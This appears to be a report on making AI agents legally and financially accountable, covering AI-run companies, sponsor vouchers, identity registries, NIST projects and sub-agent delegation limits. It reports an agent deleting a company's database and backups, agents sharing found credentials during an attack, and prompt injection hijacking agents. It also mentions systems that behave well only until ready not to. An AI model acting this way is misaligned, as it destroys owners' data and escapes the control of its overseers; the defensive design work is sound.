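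The manager should therefore give broad powers only to systems that it is confident share its goals. *How to Count AIs* imagines two copies of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy, which has the key, might at first let the other copy research taxis to the airport, then let it book one, and give it more powers as it proved reliable. The Copenhagen copy has a reason to accept because it controls no resources. A manager could even employ a system with quite different goals by letting it use some of the A-corp's computing power for its own purposes.

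Even copies of one model might not trust each other. A system can share its powers freely with its copies if its goal is for users to get help, no matter which copy provides it, but it has to treat them as competitors if its goal is to provide the help itself.

Managers will sometimes choose badly, but an A-corp whose members have conflicting goals wastes its money, runs out of computing power and stops operating. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect most surviving A-corps to have coherent goals and so to respond predictably to legal penalties.

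The reasoning resembles that for ordinary firms, but an A-corp that fails leaves unpaid bills, so creditors such as the wholesaler pay for part of the selection. The argument also assumes that a system can't easily get computing power elsewhere, for instance by stealing it. And a manager that could achieve its goal with a single large theft would not be deterred by the A-corp losing everything afterwards. *How to Count AIs* counts harms of this kind among the important objections, along with systems that behave well only until they are ready to stop doing so.

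#### Replies to other objections

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that penalties could work even on AI agents that don't feel fear and pain as people do, because their scheme requires only behaviour that responds to incentives. Today's agents already look for another way to finish a job if a tool is missing or a computer is too slow, and even bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. The article also links to an interactive simulation in which language models change their behaviour when the legal payoffs change. A short simulation is limited evidence, though, that the risk of damages would restrain an agent over months of unsupervised work.

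AI managers could also create a new A-corp for every task and leave the liabilities in shell companies with no assets. The article replies that registering and funding each one would cost money and interfere with the work, and notes that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. These burdens would discourage an honest business, but a fraudster needs only a few shells, so the rule would also have to set a minimum amount of capital.

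The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, partly because he thinks they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that A-corps would make crime easier to trace, because they connect every action to known owners. LoPucki also fears that such companies would register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib respond that large countries could deny them access to markets and computing power unless they met certain standards.

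For the same reason, *How to Count AIs* doesn't rely on voluntary adoption. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, a dishonest agent can lie about its credentials, some customers want anonymity, and others prefer not to check. Brin's plan has the same gaps, since he would enforce his scheme by having people refuse to do business with agents that don't comply. The article proposes eventually requiring agents that take significant actions in public to register, and requiring the businesses they deal with to check that registration.

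In theory, an A-corp would make a good sponsor. Its manager can watch the agents and cancel their tokens, it has assets to lose, and courts can reach both the company and its owners. If A-corps are to act as sponsors, the human owner should also be able to take the key back, so that a court can order the owner to stop the A-corp. The wholesaler would still have to check that the A-corp had enough money, as with any other company.

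### Bills in Argentina and Delaware

President Javier Milei sent the Argentine Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a category for similar companies run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). The bill defines an "automated company" as one that conducts its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation, according to Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores*. The company would have to declare this in its bylaws and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, so suppliers would at least know they were dealing with an automated company.

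CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the bill would require a human administrator to oversee the company's operations, although Milei promoted the idea as a "non-human corporation". Administrators could use AI to make decisions but would remain responsible for supervising the outcome, and the company would be liable for damage that its AI systems caused. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, thinks automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

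The administrator of the Argentine automated company has to supervise what the AI decides, whereas an A-corp's AI manager holds the key and can act without asking anyone. In both cases the company, not the AI system, is the legal person. Arbel told CNA that the bill would benefit from requiring AI agents to have a digital ID when they deal with people and companies. Without one, a supplier might know that a company was automated but not whether a particular agent belonged to it.

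Critics doubt that the administrator would make the company answerable. Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* that the bill gives these companies limited liability. Courts could go after the owners' personal assets, or bring criminal charges, only if someone caused the harm intentionally. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told her that intention is hard to prove when algorithms with no will of their own made the decisions. A sponsor's promise to pay up to a stated sum, regardless of fault, would remove the need to prove intention.

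The bill draws on an academic proposal by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic. His version includes supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee that shares liability for the company's debts, and a switch to turn the system off. According to Pessarini, the bill specifies none of these. A wholesaler would want them from a sponsor, since the insurance and the committee supply money and the switch lets someone intervene.

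The government's bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members vote with digital tokens under rules written in software. AI agents could write those rules. The bill would require token users to identify themselves. A former president of Bitcoin Argentina told CNA that this would be difficult for an industry built on anonymity. Parliamentary committees were still discussing the bill in late September 2026.

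An apparently separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, has "human responsibility" in its title. It covers automated companies, DAOs and the identification of companies' real owners.

Hadfield and colleagues report that the US state of Delaware introduced a proposal in July 2026 for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which they describe as similar. A new category would matter because Delaware's existing corporation law requires directors to be human. Anyone judging such a company as a sponsor should check whether the law requires it to disclose its owners, hold a minimum amount of capital and name a person who can stop its agents.

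Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think recognising A-corps would be a modest further step, though they would not carry over the anonymity of DAOs. Hadfield and colleagues are less sure that AI systems need any form of legal personhood. They point out that existing liability and company law can already hold someone accountable, and that people might use the new entities to shift liability onto an agent.

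### Where the chain ends

If every sponsor needs a sponsor, the wholesaler can never finish checking. An AI system might sponsor the ordering agent, a larger system might sponsor that one, and so on without end. Two AI systems could also sponsor each other, and both would pass inspection even though nobody outside the pair had promised anything. A sponsorship chain is useful only if it ends in a root sponsor, a party that others accept even though no one vouches for it.

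Brin's root sponsor is an AI system with a soul kernel. But he describes the kernel as "physically verified and vouched-for", and the owner of the computer can disown it. So whoever verifies the kernel and whoever owns the computer both back the root sponsor. He doesn't say that either of them has to pay for what the system does. Unless one of them does, the chain ends with a party that the wholesaler can identify but can't make pay.

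The alternative is to require a legal person at the top, meaning a human or an organisation that can own property and be a party to a lawsuit. The identity scheme of Hadfield and colleagues traces agents back to such a person. A company needs no further sponsor because a court can order it to pay and seize its assets if it refuses. This holds only where the court has power over the company, so a firm that vouches for agents abroad should have an office or assets in the countries where those agents do business.

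An AI system that has escaped its developer, or whose owner has gone bankrupt, may find no legal person willing to sponsor it. Under a rule that requires such a sponsor, it must find one or operate outside the law. Brin's answer has the clear advantage of giving the system some reason to identify itself, because it could earn acceptance by keeping an honest kernel. But the wholesaler would then bear the risk of an agent that nobody else would back.

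The two answers can work together if AI systems serve in the middle of the chain. A capable system could vouch for the dental practice's agent and check each order, while the insurer vouched for that system and promised to pay if it missed something. The wholesaler could accept an A-corp in place of the insurer once the law recognised such companies and this one had enough capital. If it had too little, its human owners could guarantee the shortfall with their own money, which would make them the root sponsors.

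## Issuing the voucher and letting others check it

An insurer that agrees to act as root sponsor for the dental practice's agent must put its promise into a form that a wholesaler's website can check in a second or two, even if the wholesaler doesn't know the dentist, the agent or anyone at the insurer. The basic technique is decades old, but a designer still has to decide who keeps the records and how much a shop can learn from them.

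### One voucher from issue to use

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a document and a secret number, the private key. Each private key has a matching public key, which its owner can give to anyone because, in practice, nobody can work out the private key from it. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has changed the document since. If a forger alters "$400" to "$40,000", the check fails, and without the private key he can't make a new signature that passes. A signature doesn't hide the document or show who owns the key.

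The wholesaler therefore has to find out which public key belongs to the insurer. An insurance regulator could publish the keys of the companies it licenses, after checking each company's registration and the authority of the person who submitted the key. Or the insurer could publish the key on its own website, but the wholesaler would then have to trust that nobody had forged the site's security certificate.

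Next, the purchasing cooperative's server generates the agent's own pair of keys, keeps the private key and sends the public one to the insurer. The insurer sends back a random number, and the agent's software signs the number to show that it has the private key. The harness should do the signing and keep the key away from the language model, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing it.

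The insurer then writes out its promise and signs it. An invented voucher might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Voucher number | 0417 |
| Sponsor | Harbour Mutual Insurance, company no. 553120 |
| Agent | The holder of the private key that matches public key 7f3a…c21e |
| Deployer | Northside Dental Purchasing Cooperative |
| Permitted | Orders for goods on product list D-12 (gloves, masks, paper goods) |
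| Limit | $40,000 in total |
| May be shown to | Any supplier of medical goods |
| Valid | 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027 |
| Promise | The sponsor pays for any permitted order signed with the agent's key, up to the limit, even if the order was a mistake |
| Confirm at | The sponsor's web address for checking vouchers |
| Signature | The sponsor's signature on all the fields above |

When the agent places an order, the wholesaler's site sends it a new random number. The agent signs the order and the number with its private key and returns them with the voucher. The site checks the insurer's signature using the regulator's list, then checks the agent's signature using the public key in the voucher. It compares the order with the permitted goods, the limit and the dates. For a large order, it also contacts the insurer to confirm that the voucher is still in force.

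The random number stops a thief who recorded yesterday's exchange from sending it again today. If the practice later denies having placed the order, the wholesaler can use the signature to show that it came from the agent's key. The agent should check the wholesaler's identity in the same way, since a fake shop could otherwise take the payment and ship nothing.

### Shared passwords and copied keys

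The dentist could skip all this by giving the agent her own password for the wholesaler's site, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns against it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people have quickly made a habit of giving agents their personal and workplace credentials. If the dentist does this, the wholesaler can't tell whether she or the agent placed an order, and in a dispute she may not be able to prove which of them did. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates it.

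A separate credential doesn't help much if anyone can copy and use it. Many services accept an API key, a fixed string that gives access to whoever sends it. A bearer token also works for anyone who holds it, though it can carry limits on its use. NIST points out that neither proves identity, and that people often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs. A service that only checks whether a key or token is valid can't tell its owner from an agent that found it in a file. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents found working credentials for the site and shared access information with each other, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

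A stolen copy of the glove voucher is useless without the agent's private key. Existing login systems can add similar protection with the Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession protocol, which ties a token to a key. NIST says this can prevent many kinds of token theft. Tying a token or voucher to a key doesn't help if the thief takes over the cooperative's server and places orders from there.

NIST expects more difficulty with consumers' agents than with companies' internal agents. A shop has little control over how its customers identify their agents, and may not be able to tell an agent from a person if both use the same login. NIST concludes that the secure method also has to be easy. A dentist who can paste in her password in ten seconds won't spend an hour applying for a voucher, so the cooperative or the software vendor would have to obtain it for her.

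### Adding agents to existing logins

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a website to confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted what it is trying to do. The proposal builds on two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to her account at another. For example, she can let an online calendar read her flight times from an airline, even while she is offline. OpenID Connect extends OAuth so that a provider such as Google can confirm a user's identity to other websites.

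Their design uses three tokens, which are small signed records:

- The **user's ID token** comes from the login provider and shows that the provider has authenticated this user. Ordinary logins already use it.
- The **agent-ID token** identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities, limitations and relationships to other AI systems.
- The **delegation token** carries the user's own signature and authorises the agent to act for her. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a short fingerprint calculated from the contents of each. It also sets the limits of the agent's authority, and should give an expiry date or a place to check whether she has withdrawn it.

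The dentist would log in with the provider, register the agent there and sign the delegation token. An AI company could register the agent automatically when she set it up, so she might not notice that step. The wholesaler would verify the tokens with the provider before accepting an order.

South and colleagues use an example to show why it helps to describe the agent. A doctor's AI assistant logs in to a telemedicine portal using basic credentials. The portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a routine warning that the doctor overlooks. With a description of the agent's limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person.

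The three tokens show that the dentist authorised the agent, but they aren't a voucher because none of them contains a promise from the insurer to pay. South and colleagues would also let a system link the delegation to an e-mail account, which on its own doesn't give the wholesaler someone to sue. A sponsor rule would need to add a statement signed by the insurer.

South and colleagues suggest that an agent-ID token could contain a verifiable credential, a standard form of signed statement that its holder can keep and show to others. The glove voucher could take this form. An agent can use such credentials without a central login provider and reveal only the facts a shop needs. For example, it could show the insurer's name and the voucher's remaining term without revealing the dentist's name.

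A login provider, by contrast, can track an agent from one website to the next, and the agent may need a separate authorisation at each. But OpenID Connect has mature software for renewing and withdrawing tokens and for restricting where an agent can use them. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical. They argue that companies could deploy their framework immediately, but leave several parts to future work, including how reliably software can turn a user's instructions into enforceable limits.

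Those limits go in the voucher's "Permitted" field. The wholesaler's software can check an order against a list of product codes, but "routine dental supplies" doesn't specify whether whitening gel counts. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate plain instructions into precise rules for a person to review. The reviewer can still miss a subtle mistake. South and colleagues also recommend basing the rules on the accounts, data and tools an agent may use, because these are easier to list than all the tasks it might attempt. When the limits apply to someone else's system, whoever runs that system has to enforce them, so the product list is useless if the wholesaler's site doesn't check orders against it.

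The dentist could approve unusual orders herself, but South and colleagues warn, as does NIST, that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. The voucher might therefore require her approval only for orders above $1,000.

### A registry that keeps names private

Hadfield and colleagues propose a registry that would let a shop trace an agent after something goes wrong, without learning its owner's name beforehand. The design came from an August 2026 workshop of twenty-five people from universities, AI laboratories, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry.

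Each agent registers through a third party, which ties it to a responsible legal person and gives it a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID). In login standards, "pairwise" means that each website receives a different identifier for the same user, so two sites can't use those identifiers to match their records. Hadfield and colleagues compare the PPID to a licence plate, which reveals little by itself but can lead to the person responsible. The comparison is loose because a car shows everyone the same plate.

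The registry can also hold an agent profile. Hadfield and colleagues want every profile to name the agent's principal, state what the agent may do and who approved it, and include a "bill of materials" that lists the agent's models, their test results and the company providing the agent. Other entries, such as a short description of the agent's goal, would depend on the business.

Checks are optional, and a shop can choose how much information to ask for. The wholesaler might ignore identity when an agent pays in advance. For a small order on credit, it might confirm only that the PPID exists, and for a large one it might ask for the agent's authorisation. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data in escrow. If the agent caused harm, that party would disclose some or all of the data through due process of law.

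After the order for four thousand boxes, the wholesaler would take the PPID and the signed order to court, and the court could require the escrow holder to name the dentist. Hiring a lawyer might make sense for that order, which is worth $32,000 at $8 a box, but not for an unpaid order of forty boxes, which is worth $320. A voucher that names the insurer avoids this problem and can also protect the dentist's privacy, since the wholesaler can claim from the insurer without knowing who she is.

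Hadfield and colleagues think the registry could start without new legislation or a new government body. But the checks are optional, so dishonest agents could go to shops that skip them. The registry also establishes who is responsible, but not whether they can pay. To support a sponsor rule, the profile would need to name the sponsor and state how much it had promised.

### Choosing between a registry and signed vouchers

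The wholesaler can check a signed voucher without a central record of agents and without contacting anybody, so no third party learns about the order. If the wholesaler had to query a registry for every order, the registry's operator could reconstruct a year of the practice's purchases, and so could anyone who broke into the registry. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that central registries increase the risk of exposing sensitive information, and want strict rules on what information registries collect and who may use it.

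Signed vouchers have a smaller privacy problem. If the agent shows every supplier the same voucher number and public key, suppliers can pool their records and track the agent. The insurer could prevent this by issuing a different voucher and key for each supplier, which would give the same protection as a PPID.

Checking a signature takes almost no work. Most of the work comes earlier, when the insurer examines the cooperative and its agent before signing the voucher. A registry needs staff to verify identities and respond to court orders, and it has to keep up with agents that copy themselves or merge. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years, and a separate central entry for each of the shortest-lived agents would be hard to justify.

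Even signed vouchers need some shared record, because the wholesaler can't investigate every company that claims to be an insurer. The regulator's list of keys would serve as that record and cost much less than a registry of agents. It might cover a few hundred companies and change a few times a month, and the wholesaler could keep a copy.

Signed vouchers also still work when a registry goes offline, whereas shops that depend on the registry have to turn agents away or accept them unchecked. An attacker who can alter the registry might give any agent a false identity, while one who steals an insurer's signing key can issue any number of false vouchers, but only in that insurer's name.

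However, a signature doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. The agent could show its $40,000 voucher to five wholesalers in one afternoon, and each would see an unused limit of $40,000. Together they might ship $200,000 worth of gloves. The insurer would owe five times what it intended, or some wholesalers would find that others had claimed the money first.

One solution is for the insurer to divide the sum among several vouchers, each valid at a single named supplier. Another is for the wholesaler to contact the insurer before shipping so the insurer can reserve the money, much as a bank does when a shop charges a card. This brings back a central record and lets the insurer see the order, but the insurer bears the risk and has a good reason to know. The wholesaler would also find out whether the insurer had withdrawn the voucher early.

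For ordinary purchases, the best arrangement is probably a signed voucher, a public list of sponsors' keys, and a call to the sponsor for orders above a set amount. A registry of agents is more useful when no sponsor is willing to be named on a voucher, because a court order may then be the only way to find someone responsible.

### Hardware anchors and remote attestation

Someone who copies the agent's private key from the cooperative's server can pose as the agent from anywhere. Brin's soul kernel is meant to prevent this by tying an AI system to known hardware. This works only if whoever pings the kernel can tell the real hardware from software that imitates its replies. The closest existing technique is remote attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant computer which key it holds or which software its own computer has loaded.

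The chip contains a private key that never leaves it, and its manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. As the computer starts, the chip stores a fingerprint of each program that loads. The insurer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The insurer verifies the manufacturer's certificate and the chip's signature, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it approved. The chip can also protect the agent's private key and allow its use only while the approved software is running.

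Attestation provides less than Brin wants. He asks for a physical address, but a chip's reply doesn't show where the chip is, so someone would have to inspect the building or trust the data centre's operator. He also wants each strong AI system to be a distinct individual, but one chip can answer on behalf of a thousand copies. However, attestation can check the software as well as the key, while a soul kernel only confirms that a process belongs to a given AI system, not whether the process has changed.

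For the ordering agent, the cooperative's chip could identify the harness but not the language model, which runs in the developer's data centre, so the developer's machines would have to provide their own attestation. Even a minor update changes a fingerprint, so the insurer would need to keep a current list of approved versions. By checking fingerprints, the insurer might discover that the cooperative had given the agent a web browser, even if nobody reported it. It would miss the change if the cooperative listed the agent's tools in a settings file that the chip doesn't fingerprint.

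NIST hasn't settled whether to require hardware. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask whether an agent's identity should depend on specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. One tool they are considering, SPIRE, supports attestation of running programs under a standard for giving them cryptographic identities. NIST also reports that many people expect cloud services to make better use of secure hardware, but that some agents will keep running on users' own machines. Requiring attestation for every order could exclude an honest agent on an old laptop, so the requirement makes more sense for orders of anaesthetics than for gloves.

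### What a valid check proves

The mistaken order for four thousand boxes would pass all the checks on the voucher. Gloves are on the product list, the voucher hasn't expired, and $32,000 is below the limit. The wholesaler learns that the insurer has promised to pay for the order, but not whether the dentist wanted it.

| Check | What a pass proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's signature on the voucher | The sponsor's key signed these exact terms | Whether the sponsor can pay or has withdrawn the voucher |
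| Agent's signature on a new random number | The sender can use the agent's private key | Whether an intruder controls the agent's server |
| User's ID token | A login provider authenticated the user | Her legal name, unless the provider verified it |
| Agent-ID token | The issuer made these claims about the agent | Whether the claims are true |
| Delegation token | The user authorised the agent within these limits | Whether the agent is doing what she wanted, and who will pay if it isn't |
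| PPID | The registry ties the identifier to a legal person | Who that person is, and whether they have any money |
| Remote attestation | A genuine chip holds this key or recorded this software | Whether the software is safe, and what the agent has read since it started |

An agent can do great damage with genuine permission. In May 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a software company for car businesses, came across mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's main database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. A narrower permission might have prevented this, but checking the agent's identity would not have.

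An outsider can also misuse an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, which is called prompt injection. If hidden text on a web page causes the ordering agent to buy four thousand boxes, the agent's signature on the order will still be valid. The agent may also change while its voucher stays the same. Biometric Update reports that John Fiske, who chairs a discussion group on identity risks at the Kantara Initiative, calls this "identity drift". Short expiry dates would help, because the insurer would have to look at the agent again before renewing the voucher.

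A voucher provides some indirect evidence of an agent's quality, since an insurer with money at stake has a reason to examine the agent. But an insurer may accept a careless agent for a high enough premium, and the wholesaler doesn't see the premium. The wholesaler should therefore keep its own safeguards, such as asking for confirmation of any order a hundred times larger than usual.

### NIST's agent identity project

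NIST's work on agent identity began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026 and open to comments until 2 April. The paper proposes using commercially available products to demonstrate how businesses can apply existing identity standards to agents. It limits the first stage to agents inside organisations, which have more control over those agents and the systems they use. This excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's agent placing an order with a wholesaler.

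The paper received more than 600 responses. Kotz describes comments from two coalitions concerned with cybersecurity and digital identity, which asked for lasting logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. In mid-November 2026, its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback accepted on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", because an executive order in September told federal agencies to use that term for AI.

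In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten principles for agent identity. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

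The principles cover consumers' agents as well as those in businesses, which makes the project more relevant to the wholesaler's problem. But tracing an agent to whoever launched it might lead only to the cooperative, and wouldn't show that an insurer had agreed to pay. Biometric Update also reports that NIST acknowledges current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

The practical demonstrations have not yet taken place. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a conference talk on 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned, and the detailed guide for organisations is to follow from that work. David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". A wholesaler that wanted to accept vouchers today would itself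 have to agree with each insurer on the fields, the product lists and the method of confirmation.

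## Extending the chain to agents that make other agents

The dental practice's ordering agent starts three sub-agents to buy gloves, masks and paper goods, one product each. Each sub-agent contacts a different wholesaler, and each wholesaler asks who answers for the sub-agent. The insurer's voucher covers only the holder of the ordering agent's private key. If the ordering agent gave all three a copy of that key, nobody could tell the four agents apart or cut off one without cutting off the rest. Each sub-agent therefore needs its own key and its own voucher, which someone has to sign.

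Not every sub-agent needs a voucher. If the ordering agent starts a fourth sub-agent to read the practice's stock records, that sub-agent reports only to its parent and never needs an outside party to trust it. The ordering agent signs any resulting order, and its own voucher covers it. The fourth sub-agent might still delete the stock records, but the practice can prevent that by limiting the sub-agent's permissions.

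### Approval by the parent or by the root

Under parent approval, the ordering agent signs its sub-agents' vouchers and attaches its own. The wholesaler checks the sub-agent's voucher against the ordering agent's public key, then the ordering agent's voucher against the insurer's. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do while they run, checks a chain of this kind from the lowest agent upwards. Signing is almost instant and requires no work from the insurer, but the insurer now answers for three agents it has never examined. If hidden instructions on a web page take over the ordering agent, it could start a hundred sub-agents for the attacker and sign for all of them.

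Under root approval, the insurer signs every voucher itself. It can refuse a sub-agent that runs on a model it distrusts, and it always knows how many agents it is backing. But waiting for approval slows the work. If each approval takes two minutes, a sub-agent that needs thirty seconds to place an order spends four times as long waiting for permission. Kimi K2.5's makers claim it can direct 100 sub-agents, and approving that many would take more than three hours.

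The insurer could instead set conditions in advance and let parents approve any sub-agent that meets them. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), the credential at the top of the chain fixes how many levels may follow, and agents delegate within that limit. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose more conditions, covering how many sub-agents an agent may create, how many levels deep, on which models and computers, with how much money and for how long. They set these in advance because agents can create sub-agents faster than any responsible person could review them.

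The insurer might allow the dental practice ten sub-agents, one level deep, on two named models. Software can enforce these limits without a person. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for connecting agents, a parent requests each child's credential from a central program, which checks the parent's chain, the requested permissions and the depth before issuing it. Such a program can't judge whether the sub-agent's instructions make sense, so the insurer should still approve each sub-agent that could do serious harm, such as one that orders anaesthetics.

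### Narrowing permissions on the way down

Most of these designs include a narrowing rule, under which a child may hold only permissions that its parent holds. An ordering agent without permission to order anaesthetics can't grant it to the glove buyer. The rule makes parent approval much safer because it limits the permissions a compromised parent can grant.

Checking that each child's spending limit is no higher than its parent's doesn't cap total spending. The three sub-agents could each have a limit of $40,000 and spend $120,000 between them. If each started three more with the same limit, and each of those did the same, the 27 agents at the third level could spend $1.08 million without any exceeding its own limit.

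The parent therefore has to divide its budget instead of copying it. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that start other agents, does this with "fuel", an allowance that an agent uses up. A child borrows fuel from its parent, and the system refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel. The loan returns to the parent when the child retires.

Suppose the ordering agent lends $15,000 to the glove buyer, $10,000 to the mask buyer and $5,000 to the paper buyer. The glove buyer starts a sub-agent for nitrile gloves, and that sub-agent starts another for urgent deliveries. The last column shows what remains of each agent's total after the urgent buyer places a $1,000 order.

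| Agent | May buy | Receives | Lends | Keeps | Left after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent | Gloves, masks, paper goods | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $39,000 |
| Glove buyer | Gloves | $15,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $14,000 |
| Nitrile buyer | Nitrile gloves | $6,000 | $1,500 | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| Urgent buyer | Nitrile gloves, next-day delivery | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 | $500 |

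Dividing the budget would also have prevented the mistaken order for four thousand boxes. The order cost $32,000, which was within the ordering agent's limit, but the glove buyer's $15,000 would have paid for at most 1,875 boxes at $8 each. The drawback is that if masks cost more than expected, for example, the mask buyer has to stop and ask for more money while the paper buyer's $5,000 sits unused.

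Permissions that aren't numbers are harder to compare. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that narrowing requires a way to rank permissions from wider to narrower, and that this ranking differs from one field to another. Their system relies on structures that already exist, such as a document inside a folder inside a workspace. The wholesaler's equivalent would be a product catalogue, which would show that nitrile gloves are a kind of glove but not whether another supplier's "hygiene consumables" fall within "paper goods".

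The simplest version of the rule would limit every agent to the permissions on file for the agent at the top of the chain. In *L3M* this fails one level down, because a child also gets access to its parent's own records, which the parent's file doesn't list.

Some systems hardly narrow permissions. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every sub-agent has the same tools as its parent and the same ability to start others, down to three levels by default. This complies with the narrowing rule, which allows equal permissions, but the rule then gives the sponsor no protection. Permissions can also spread upwards. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding tool, when a user gives a background sub-agent lasting permission for something, the whole session gets it, including the main agent.

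### A signature for every sub-agent

In *AESP*, Wang (2026) designed the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency. The protocol combines root approval with a divided budget. The root is the agents' human owner, who signs a certificate for each agent stating its powers, the largest payment it may make alone and an expiry date. The certificate also contains a fingerprint of a more detailed policy, so nobody can change the policy without the owner's signature.

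The agents never hold the signing keys. A separate program holds them and runs eight checks on each payment before signing it. It checks the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether this is the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

Agents can form a hierarchy up to five levels deep by default. Creating a sub-agent requires the owner's signature on its certificate and policy. The program then accepts the policy only if the sub-agent's powers are a subset of its parent's and its limits fit within the parent's remaining budget. Every payment by a sub-agent also reduces the parent's budget, so a whole branch can't spend more than the budget of the agent at its top.

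If a payment request fails the checks, the program sends it to the owner's phone with a list of the agents above the one that made it. By default, the request lapses if she doesn't approve it within 30 minutes. A parent agent can't approve it for her. Blycha and colleagues propose the same ban, because letting a parent approve its own sub-agents' requests would give the decision back to the group the review is meant to check.

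The protocol demands a lot of the owner's attention. Wang warns that an attacker could trigger 50 requests in 30 minutes to wear the owner down until she approves them without reading. The current design doesn't limit the number of requests. Blycha and colleagues would set a maximum rate for the whole group. If the group exceeded it, software would reduce the group's permissions or stop it from creating sub-agents until the responsible person caught up.

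The protection also depends on agents having no other route to the keys, because a compromised agent that can reach the signing functions directly bypasses all eight checks. Wang has published working software with 208 tests, but not yet the results of the planned evaluation. He expects the checks to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or delaying at most 5% of legitimate ones. It is unclear how the 90% figure fits the design, which sends payments that fail a check to the owner instead of blocking them.

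AESP protects the owner's money but gives the wholesaler no guarantee. An insurer could take the owner's place at the top of the hierarchy and add one. But the insurer would then have to sign for every sub-agent of every customer, whereas the owner has to sign only for her own agents.

### A hundred thousand agents

A chain limited to five levels can still contain many agents. Suppose an insurer vouches for ten agents, each of them starts ten sub-agents, and this continues down to the fifth level. The total is 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 agents. At ten seconds each, the insurer would need almost 13 days of nonstop work to approve them all. Under parent approval, it would approve only the first ten.

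Limiting each agent to three sub-agents instead of ten reduces the total across five levels from 111,110 agents to 363. By default, Claude Code limits depth to three layers and the number of sub-agents running at once to twenty, though the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* lists exceptions to the second limit.

*LCM* (2026), a system for managing what agents keep in memory, does not limit how many levels deep a chain of sub-agents can go. Before a sub-agent can start another, it must declare which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will still do itself. This prevents an endless chain of agents that each pass on the whole job, and no runaway delegation occurred in the system's evaluation. A sponsor would still need to limit the total number of agents, since a large job can be divided many times.

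Long chains are also less reliable. A link is sound if the party above chose the agent below with reasonable care and gave it the right limits. Five links connect an agent at the fifth level to the insurer. If each link has an independent probability of 0.99 of being sound, the probability that the whole chain is sound is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. If the probability for each link is 0.95, the probability for the chain is about 0.77. Of the 100,000 agents at the fifth level, about 4,900 would have a faulty link above them in the first case and about 22,600 in the second. For the whole chain to have a 0.99 probability of being sound, each link would need a probability of about 0.998.

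These probabilities are invented, and assuming independence could make the result too high or too low. A chain of five links, each sound 95% of the time, is sound only 75% of the time if no two links ever fail together, because the five 5% risks add up. If all five always fail together, the chain is sound 95% of the time.

Agents built on the same model may be more likely to fail together, because the same misleading web page can fool all of them. That makes the average chain more reliable, but it is worse for the insurer. Independent faults would produce a few claims at a time, while a shared fault could produce claims from thousands of agents on the same day.

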